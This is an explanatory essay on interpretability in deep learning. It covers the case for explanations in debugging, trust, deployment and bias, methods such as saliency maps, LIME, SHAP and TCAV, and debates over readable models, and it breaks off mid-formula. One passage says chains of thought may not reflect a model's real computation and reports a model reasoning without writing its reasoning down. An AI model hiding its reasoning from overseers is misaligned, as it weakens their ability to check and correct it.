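# Why interpretability matters for deep learning: debugging, trust, deployment and bias

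## Opaque models and the ways of explaining them

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. The need for it is most pressing in deep learning, the branch of the field behind current image classifiers, translation systems and chatbots. A deep learning model turns an input into an output by arithmetic on millions or billions of numbers that no engineer picked by hand. Researchers call a model opaque, or a black box, when a person can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation between them.

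Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability* lists the usual reasons for wanting more than a model's output, and four of them recur throughout the debate. A developer whose model has made a mistake wants to find the cause and fix it. A doctor looking at a single prediction wants to know whether to trust it. Before deploying a model, a carmaker or hospital wants some assurance that the model will behave safely in conditions the tests did not cover. A lender wants to know whether its model rejects people because of their race or sex.

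### A network that reads chest X-rays

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. This produces one number, which feeds into the next layer. The numbers that the units produce for a particular input are called activations. They differ from one input to the next, while the weights are fixed after training.

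*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a network of this kind with 121 layers. The network takes a frontal chest X-ray, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and gives a probability that the patient has pneumonia. It was trained on X-rays from a public collection of 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. The collection's creators used software to extract diagnoses from the written radiology reports instead of having radiologists label the images. In the training data, "pneumonia" therefore means that the software found pneumonia in the report.

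LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights of a network to knobs that fix how an input becomes an output. Training is the turning of the knobs. The computer runs an X-ray through the network, compares the output with the label, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. For CheXNet the loss on one image is

$$L = -a\,y\log p \;-\; b\,(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the label is pneumonia and 0 if not, $p$ is the network's probability of pneumonia, $a$ is the share of training images without pneumonia and $b$ the share with it. The logarithms make a confident mistake very costly. The factors $a$ and $b$ balance the two classes, since otherwise a network could score well on a rare disease by answering "no" to everybody. The training program then works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the amount by which the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed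 slightly, and it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Rajpurkar and colleagues did this in batches of 16 images, starting from the weights of a network already trained on everyday photographs, and kept the version with the lowest loss on images they had set aside.

Nobody told the network what pneumonia looks like, but it performed well. The team compared it with four radiologists on 420 test images, scoring each reader against the labels of the others. The network reached an F1 score of 0.435, against an average of 0.387 for the radiologists. The F1 score combines the share of a reader's positive calls that are correct with the share of positive cases the reader finds.

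Reading a deep network's weights does not show a person why it gave a particular answer, even though the weights hold everything the network has learned. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) observes that a list of all the parameters and operations is a complete explanation of a network. But the more complete an explanation is, the harder it tends to be to read. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion operations to classify one picture. A person doing one operation a second would need more than three hundred years to check the arithmetic, and would still not know which features of the picture mattered, because no single weight stands for "cloudy patch in the lower left lung" and the effect of each weight depends on the others. Developers set up the conditions in which a model learns, but they do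 not design the mechanism that results. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that generative models are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah.

### Transparency and explanation after the fact

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used the word "interpretability" to mean quite different things, and he separated two families of meaning. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, and it does not necessarily reveal the model's mechanism.

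A model can be transparent in three ways. It is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. Doing this for CheXNet would take centuries. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that training will settle on a single solution. Such proofs exist for linear models, which add up weighted inputs, but Lipton notes that deep learning has no comparable guarantee.

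He was also sceptical of calling linear models and decision trees inherently interpretable. A person can't hold a linear model with thousands of inputs in mind, and a small neural network may be easier to follow than an enormous tree. Even a readable weight can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

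Still, some models are simple or structured enough to read directly, and these inherently interpretable models need no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression, a linear method, on inputs such as the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments, and it cites interpretability as a reason for the choice. Using an interpretable model is harder with X-rays. A scoring rule over some fifty thousand pixels would be no more readable than CheXNet, so somebody would first have to turn each picture into named findings, and if a neural network did that, its own workings would be opaque too.

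Post-hoc methods explain a trained model without changing it, which is much of their appeal. Doctors explain their diagnoses in a similar way, giving reasons even though nobody can trace the neurons involved. But because a post-hoc explanation comes from outside the model's mechanism, it can be clear and plausible yet wrong about the model. Most arguments over these methods are therefore about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes.

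### Scoring the parts of an input

Rajpurkar and colleagues extended CheXNet to 14 conditions. One of the X-rays they published shows a patient with a collapsed lung and a chest tube, the drain that doctors insert to treat it. The network correctly reported a collapsed lung, but its score may have depended on the tube rather than the lung, since patients with a chest tube have usually been diagnosed already. The methods below help investigate this in different ways.

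Feature attribution is the most common kind of post-hoc explanation: it gives each part of the input a score for its part in the output. When the input is an image and the scores form a heat map over its pixels, the result is a saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed one from the gradient. Let $S_c(I)$ be the network's score for class $c$ on image $I$. For a particular grey-scale image $I_0$, the map's value at the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

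$$M_{ij} = \left|\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\,\right| \quad \text{evaluated at } I = I_0 .$$

The reasoning starts from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the derivatives are that function's weights. A single backward pass, as used in training, computes all of them, so the map takes very little computation. A bright pixel marks sensitivity, meaning that a small change there would move the score a lot. This is not quite the same as evidence, because the absolute value discards whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. Lipton adds that the map may look very different after a change to a single pixel.

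CheXNet's heat maps are made with a related technique, class activation mapping. The network's last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse grids of activations that keep the rough layout of the image. Rajpurkar and colleagues multiplied each grid by its weight for the disease in question, added up the results and enlarged the sum to cover the X-ray. For the patient with the tube, a highlighted patch on the affected side would be somewhat reassuring, but the same patch may well cover a tube that lies across the lung.

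A local surrogate takes a different route: it replaces the network, in the neighbourhood of one input, by a simple model that people can read. The best known is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. For an image it goes as follows. The program cuts the picture into superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels that resemble one another. It makes many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs every copy through the network to record the output. It gives each copy an importance that shrinks with its distance from the original. Then it fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from the list of patches present, by minimising

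$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the network's output for the copy $z$, $g(z')$ is the linear model's prediction from the patches that remain, and $\pi(z)$ is the closeness of the copy to the original. A cap on the number of patches, ten in the authors' image example, keeps the answer short. The weights of the surviving patches are the explanation.

Because the procedure needs only inputs and outputs, it works on any model. It was slow on large networks when it appeared, taking around ten minutes to explain one image on Google's Inception classifier. The LIME paper describes two other limits. If the network is highly nonlinear even close to the image, no linear model will match it, although the program can measure and report the misfit. An explanation in terms of patches also cannot express a cause that is not a patch, such as the sepia tone that leads a model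 to label photographs "retro". The equivalent for an X-ray would be a network that responds to the overall exposure of the film. LIME does better with the chest tube, provided that the tube gets its own patch, because the analyst can see whether the score falls when that patch is hidden.

Shapley-value methods borrow a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. They start from the model's average output over many patients, reveal the features of one patient's image one at a time, and record how much the expected output changes at each step. Each change depends on which features were revealed earlier, so a feature's score is its average change over every possible order. The scores add up to the difference between the average output and the output for this patient. Lundberg and Lee call the result SHAP, and they showed that LIME and several other methods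 produce explanations of the same additive form. In practice the program has to sample, since the number of combinations doubles with every added feature. It also has to assume what the model would have produced with a feature missing, and this choice materially affects the scores, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). For example, the program could replace a hidden patch of lung with grey or with tissue from another patient's scan, and the two can give different scores.

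### Concepts, training examples and the inside of the network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed TCAV, which tests a network for a concept the analyst chooses. The concept can be one that radiologists think in, such as "chest tube", rather than pixels or patches. To test for it, the analyst would collect some X-rays with tubes and some random ones, run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer. The analyst would then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary would represent the concept. For each X-ray labelled "collapsed lung", the program computes whether a small push of the activations in that direction would raise the network's score for the condition. The TCAV score is the fraction of those X-rays for which it would.

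Any random set of images also yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. They tried the method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the scores showed that in mild cases it was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the higher grade. The doctor who reviewed the result said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. The method is limited to concepts that the analyst thinks to test.

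Another approach traces a prediction back to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if one training example had been absent. For CheXNet the direct answer would take one retraining for each of its 98,637 training images. Their shortcut estimates the effect of giving example $z$ slightly more weight in training on the loss for a test case:

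$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The gradient on the right describes how $z$ pulls on the network's weights, the matrix $H$ of second derivatives describes how strongly the rest of the data holds the weights in place, and the gradient on the left converts the resulting shift into a change in the test loss. A negative value means the example is helpful. The derivation assumes a well-behaved loss with a single minimum, which deep networks lack. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched real retraining for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and they argue that the estimates stay informative for networks. For the patient with the collapsed lung, a list of influential images full of tubes would suggest that the network relies on the tubes. However, *RelatIF* (2020) documents that the same small set of training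 examples tends to top the list for many different inputs, so the list explains little about any one of them.

Other researchers study the activations themselves, in recent years mostly those of language models. The first obstacle was that single units seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. One unit in an image classifier responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. According to the leading theory, superposition, a network with more concepts than units packs several concepts into each unit. To separate them, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split the activations into many parts, few of them active at once, in the hope that people can name the parts. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* describes the company's version, dictionary learning, as a way to find how a model represents ideas such as "friendship", "screwdrivers" or "Paris".

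Researchers now disagree about whether a second network is needed to interpret the first. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that units in the early image classifier were hard to interpret because of ordinary flaws in its design, and that after common improvements 99 to 100 per cent of the units in its last layer are easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report more mixed results from language models, where single units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some teams have also become somewhat less ambitious. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to more practical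 problems, and Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

Unlike X-ray classifiers, language models also produce a chain of thought, the reasoning text they write before their answers. This text is in plain English and takes no extra work to read, but it is output, like the answer, and is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer. Before such models existed, Lipton pointed out that a system trained on examples of human explanations may give plausible ones that do not describe its own decisions. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which leaves less reasoning for a reader to check.

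### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why CheXNet flagged a particular patient, and a global explanation describes what the model responds to in general. Saliency maps, LIME, Shapley values, influence rankings and chains of thought are primarily local, while TCAV gives one number for a whole class of images. A readable scoring rule provides both kinds of explanation, since the rule describes the model's general behavior and applying it to a case explains that prediction. Analyses of activations can be local or global.

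Local explanations are a less reliable guide to a model's overall behaviour than they seem. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that a feature can matter a great deal for one input and little overall, or the other way round. They propose showing the user a small set of explained cases, which an algorithm picks to be representative. Kim and colleagues give the example of saliency maps for two photographs of cats, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", the viewer has to go through the pictures one by one and form an impression. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that local explanation suits a person who needs a justification for a particular decision, and global explanation suits scientific work and the search for bias. A hospital that worries about chest tubes needs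 global explanation, and should take little reassurance from a single heat map that looks fine.

### How researchers test explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the demand for explanation to goals that developers cannot fully specify. They wrote that their colleagues too often judged explanations by the standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three grades of evaluation that differ in cost and in how much they establish.

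Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task, or part of it. For CheXNet, radiologists would diagnose patients with and without the heat maps to see whether the maps help them catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation from another human would have helped. This evidence bears directly on the system's purpose, but collecting it is slow and expensive because it takes radiologists' time.

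Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. The experimenter may show participants two explanations and ask which is better. In a stricter test, forward simulation, participants receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In a variant, they say what would have to change in the input to change the output. Gilpin and colleagues relay a warning that people favour simple descriptions, so researchers who rely on these preferences may end up with explanations that persuade rather than inform.

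Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. The researcher instead measures a formal property that stands in for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features in a linear model. This avoids the time and expense of human studies, and it suits methods that are not yet mature. But the measurement is useful only to the extent that the property tracks human understanding. For example, counting the patches highlighted on an X-ray doesn't show whether a radiologist would make better use of ten than of fifty. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend first establishing the link between the property and human understanding in experiments with people.

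## The argument for explanation and the case against it

A hospital can find out how often a chest X-ray model is wrong by running it on test images and counting the errors, and it needs no explanation to do so. The case for explanation starts from what that count leaves out. In outline:

1. A test score measures a model only against the objective and the test data that its developers chose.
2. For some tasks, people have aims that nobody can fully express in an objective or in test data.
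3. On such a task a model can therefore score well and still fail people's aims, without the score showing it.
4. Somebody who understands how the model reaches its outputs can check its method against all the aims, written and unwritten.
5. So for these tasks people have reason to want an explanation as well as a score.

Few people dispute that a test measures only what its designers put into it. People disagree about whether they could write down more of their aims if they tried, and whether the available explanations are good enough to check anything.

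### Aims that nobody can write down in full

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the gap incompleteness and describe five kinds. The first arises in science, where the goal is knowledge and there is no formula for knowledge that a computer could maximise. An astronomer who trains a model on galaxies can at best ask for explanations and try to learn from them how galaxies form. The second concerns safety, because the makers of a semi-autonomous car cannot list every situation in which it might fail. The third concerns ethics. A lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, and a developer who protects the obvious groups can still miss a bias that nobody thought of. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in language software, picked up gender stereotypes from ordinary text, which their makers had not planned for. Fourth, an objective may be a stand-in for the real goal.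 For example, a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control may ignore whether patients will keep taking the treatment. Fifth, two goals can compete, as privacy does with accurate prediction. Even when each has an exact definition, people may not know how much of one they must give up for the other, and have to decide case by case.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position from several sensor readings may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the error and reason with it. Likewise, a statistician can calculate the margin of error in CheXNet's score on 420 X-rays, and more images would shrink it. But if the network relies on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs, more images from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the tubes will be in those images too.

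Doshi-Velez and Kim do not think a system needs explaining if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated it in real use so well that they trust the system's decisions, imperfect as they are. An ad server plausibly meets the first condition and aircraft collision avoidance the second. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, also exempt outputs that a person can check and correct afterwards, such as an outline of the heart's chambers on a scan. However, they would want even a very reliable self-driving car to be interpretable, because after a crash somebody has to find the cause, and a long safety record is not much help with that.

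Lipton argues for interpretability on the grounds that a model's training objective can differ from what matters when people use it. An employer wants a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but can directly optimise only productivity. The world may also change after training, sometimes because of the model. For example, credit applicants can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming more likely to repay. A model that rates pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals have treated them intensively, would endanger them if hospitals used it to decide whom to treat.

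He also questions the claim that interpretability is needed for trust. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, sufficient accuracy justifies it and interpretability "would serve no purpose". He considers several other meanings. Trust might be a feeling of ease with a model one understands, or confidence that it will perform well on the real objective and not just the training objective. It might also be a willingness to hand over control, which depends on where the errors fall. If a model fails only on cases that people also get wrong, handing over control loses nothing, but if it fails on cases that people get right, supervision is still useful. A hospital could check this by comparing the network's mistakes with its radiologists' on each X-ray. Explanation is therefore most useful when trust means confidence about the real objective, which is the same point as the incompleteness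 argument.

### What each motive requires

If this is why people need explanations, the four motives require quite different ones. A developer looking for a fault can spend days on a long, technical explanation. It has to point to a cause, but it doesn't have to be right every time, because the developer can test it and loses only an afternoon if it is wrong. For example, a developer who suspects that the model relies on chest tubes can mask them out, or retrain without them, and see whether the errors change.

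A doctor deciding whether to trust one prediction has only minutes and usually can't check the explanation. The explanation has to be short, use medical concepts and be faithful for this particular patient, not just on average. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people can't trust an explanation method that is correct 90 per cent of the time, because they don't know which explanations are wrong. The explanation must also be able to lower the doctor's trust. Rudin, Chen and colleagues write that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". An explanation that looks equally convincing for right and wrong predictions doesn't help the doctor make that decision.

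Before deployment, a safety engineer or a hospital board wants an explanation that shows how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that such questions vary in scope. An engineer may want to check a fixed list of scenarios, such as sensor readings that send a car 10 centimetres off the road, or a general property such as safe urban driving. The general property is harder to check with an explanation, because it has to hold in rare conditions as well as ordinary ones. An explanation that is faithful to the model on 99 inputs in 100 could miss the behaviour that the engineer is worried about.

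Two groups need explanations when a lending model may be biased. Auditors and ethicists need a global explanation that shows which attributes influence the decisions, and they have time to study it. An explanation that only predicts the decisions well isn't enough, because postcode and race may predict them equally well when the model uses only one of them. A rejected applicant needs a local explanation and may want to challenge the decision, which is a legal right in some places. Lipton suggests that this requires an explanation whose claims can be shown to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are. For example, an applicant could use bank statements to dispute the claim "You made three late payments."

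### Testing behaviour instead of explaining it

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that people should study how a model behaves. People already do this with other devices. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients check their pulse after getting a pacemaker and gradually stop worrying.

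The argument begins by treating a model as a tool that always gives the same output for the same input. To trust it is to expect it to fulfil a contract, which consists of the data it will meet, some tasks that measure its behaviour, and a rule for what counts as success. Its trustworthiness is then a probability:

$$P\bigl(S(f, T, D) = 1 \;\big|\; B\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D$ the distribution of data, $T$ the set of tasks, $S$ the rule that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $B$ the evidence about the model's behaviour. Each task is a computable function of what the model does, and may measure accuracy, fairness, privacy or anything else. Shen then ranks the kinds of access a person can have to a model. Some people do not know it exists, some know of it but can barely run it, some can run it at will without seeing inside, and some also understand its workings. Anyone who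 can run the model at will can measure every task in the contract, and so can judge trust without seeing inside it.

This follows from the definitions, but they assume that people can state what they want as a computable function, and the incompleteness argument is that they cannot. Shen replies that people should work harder at stating their aims instead of falling back on explanations. That is reasonable advice for fairness, which has dozens of definitions, some of them contradictory, because choosing one forces a lender to be clear about its aim. The advice is less useful against failures that nobody has imagined, because nobody can write a test for them. Shen also admits that testing can take enormous effort in practice.

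On whether understanding a model is enough to trust it, Shen compares understanding a model with reading a program. Engineers may trust a short program after reading it, but they test a long one, just as regulators want drug trials even when the theory behind a drug is plausible. This seems right for deep networks. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that black-box interaction is necessary for trust, but Shen allows in the text that knowing the internals can be enough for a simple model with a simple contract.

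On debugging, Shen points out that a bug is unwanted behaviour, which engineers can find with altered or hostile inputs and repair with new data, a different loss function or further training. None of this strictly requires looking inside the model. But Shen concedes that interpretability can work with little or no data, and that it can help people whose aims are still vague, as when somebody sees that a model is unfair before working out which definition of fairness it violates. It is especially useful for predicting failure. If an explanation shows that a classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon in the picture, one can predict that it will fail on sauce without spoons. But even a dozen sensible-looking explanations are poor evidence that a model will succeed.

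That concession suggests using explanations to identify possible faults and tests to check for them. An explanation of the chest X-ray network might raise the suspicion about tubes, and the hospital could then test the network on X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs, which nobody would have had a reason to collect before.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, reject the contrast between explaining a model and testing it. Two models can behave identically on a benchmark while one relies on a sound mechanism and the other on a brittle shortcut, so they want evaluation to cover the mechanism too. Interpretation could then help to repair known failures, detect faulty mechanisms behind correct outputs and predict failures. But to do this, its claims must meet the scientific standards of being falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

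Their main example shows how hard that is. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor", and researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form. Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron may then detect doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would not. Researchers can't distinguish the two using sentences like those in the training data, so they have to test the explanation by checking the model's behaviour on sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs.

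Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods against their standards. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that experts have named, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then base their output on them. Attention maps show which parts of the input a network weights most heavily. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a concept from the network's activations.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
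|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three criteria, so the claim that interpretation is a form of evaluation is mostly about what interpretation could become. For now, the claim gives a hospital little reason to replace tests with explanations.

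### Using readable models in the first place

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, agrees that people need to understand high-stakes decisions, and for that reason wants them to use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would be an equivalent model that people could read, and they could discard the original. Her argument applies to what she means by an explanation, a second model that imitates the first, but not to every true statement about a model. For example, "This network's score falls when the tube is hidden" may be entirely correct even though it leaves out nearly everything the network does.

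Her other, more damaging complaint is that an imitation can match a model's predictions while using different features. For example, COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it and, because race mattered in the linear model, accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations.

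She also doubts that courts need COMPAS at all. A program called CORELS searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

$$\frac{\text{errors}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and $\lambda$ is the price of a rule. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule earns its place only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, the program found the best list in under a minute. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors, and otherwise predicts none. Its rates of true and false positives are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs over 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype one input in a hundred, more than half of the forms will contain an error. Assuming the slips are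 independent, the figure is about 73 per cent.

The example is strong evidence against COMPAS but weak evidence about deep learning. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and by Rudin's own account people could read it if the company published it. It is opaque because it is a trade secret. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) similarly argues that people often overstate technical opacity and that operators could disclose a good deal about even the most opaque algorithm.

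Rudin's general case rests on the Rashomon effect. The statistician Leo Breiman used this name, from the Japanese film, for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. For a class of models $F$ with training loss $L$, the Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le \min_{g \in F} L(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

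*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that when the set of accurate models is large, it is likely to include a simple one. If each model is a point in a space where similar functions are close together, a large enough set of accurate models contains a whole ball around some complicated function, such as a high-degree polynomial. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones, so the ball probably also contains a lower-degree polynomial, which is accurate because every model in the ball is.

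*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noisy outcomes make the set of about equally good models large. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again, for example, depends partly on chance, such as whether he finds a job. Such noise makes the measured loss vary more and complicated models do worse on new data. Analysts respond by choosing from a smaller class of simpler models, and a larger fraction of that class is about equally good.

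The theory implies that an accurate simple model is likely to exist, but someone still has to find it, and the search can be computationally very hard. The simpler model may also be a polynomial of lower degree, which a judge might not be able to read. And if many good models exist, the reasoning in a readable one is only one of several possibilities. In an interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin says that a variable can be important in one good model and unimportant in another, so she looks for variables that matter across the whole set. A scientist who wants to learn about the world should probably do the same.

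Her practical evidence comes from New York's power grid, where her team tried to predict manhole fires and other failures from repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. She told AIhub that her first attempt with a black box "was a disaster" and recommended repairs that made no sense. On a fixed version of the data, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The larger gains came when the engineers could read simple models and point out mistakes in the data. This is one practitioner's experience, and nobody ran a parallel project where the engineers worked from explanations of a black box instead. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that interpretability always reduces accuracy.

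Rudin's argument applies less easily to images and language. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits it to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is no noise to produce many good models, and she accepts that very complex networks dominate vision and language. X-ray diagnoses can be noisy, since radiologists disagree, but that does not make a rule over raw pixels readable. For such data, Rudin, Chen and colleagues propose networks with partly readable workings, such as ones that classify an image by comparing it with known cases, and they maintain that these lose no accuracy even on difficult benchmarks. Rudin has no such proposal for large language models. She told AIhub that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them.

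She accepts black boxes for advertising, and for tasks such as outlining organs on a scan, where a person can correct the result. In 2018 she proposed a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or, more weakly, a duty to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Lipton worries that a preference for transparency could reduce predictive power and, in medicine, harm patients' health. Her rule largely avoids this because it applies only where accuracy is equal, but that condition would also exempt many deep networks.

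### The opacity of human decision-makers

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect a double standard. They argue that people demand more transparency of algorithms than human decision-makers can offer, possibly because people overestimate how transparent humans are. The reasons people give for their decisions are often rationalisations that don't match how they decided. Young (2022) reports that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly think people wrongly believe they understand human decision-making. A hiring committee explains its decision with remarks like "Candidate A's references are unconvincing" (an example from *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, 2022), and nobody asks what happened in the members' brains. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, concludes that it will often be enough to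 explain an automated decision in terms of reasons, provided the explanation tracks the system's behaviour.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that people may be just as opaque as AI systems but denies that this settles the matter. He argues that human opacity is at least familiar. Human minds evolved slowly and work in much the same way, so people can anticipate one another's failings, including their prejudices. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals, and they could discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Hill offers little evidence that they do, and part of his case rests on scenarios in which AI destroys humanity, which have no obvious bearing on a lending model. But Lipton gives a more ordinary example of unfamiliar failure. Image classifiers can change their answers when a picture is altered in ways no person would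 notice.

Institutions have also had a long time to build checks around human judgement. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) mentions written criteria, unconscious bias training and panel decisions. These checks partly make up for the fact that nobody can see a decision-maker's reasoning. Organisations are still working out which checks algorithms need.

The comparison between people and machines can equally support asking more of people. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that an opaque procedure can threaten the autonomy of those it affects even when it works very well, whether a person or a machine carries it out. Human explanations are also a poor model for machine explanations. Lipton cites college admissions, where praise for "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination, and he warns that developers who optimise explanations to please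 people may likewise produce plausible but misleading ones.

Models are easier to examine than people in one respect. As Shen notes, a model gives the same output every time it receives the same input. An auditor can therefore submit a loan application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the answers. The same test is harder to run on a loan officer, who would probably remember the first application.

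## Faults that researchers found by examining trained models

The argument that interpretability helps with debugging rests largely on a few published cases in which researchers examined an accurate model and found that it relied on something it should have ignored. The cases support this argument more strongly when an explanation revealed a fault nobody had suspected than when a test on new data had already revealed the fault and the explanation only added detail.

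### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict whether a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which revisits the project, reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

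Another model was a list of readable rules, which was less accurate than the networks. According to one rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, so a hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. The pattern was real because, as Lipton explains, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they died less often than others.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned to link asthma with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues do not report that anybody checked, although it would have been easy to change "no asthma" to "asthma" in some patient records and see whether the predicted risk fell. The researchers also knew how to repair the networks, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried that the networks might have learned other, similar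 patterns. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia, and nobody would have known to correct it. So the project used logistic regression instead of the networks. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could fix it by changing one weight.

Researchers found this fault in a readable model and rejected the neural networks because they suspected the same fault there. The case supports Rudin's preference for readable models more than it supports explaining opaque ones.

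In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

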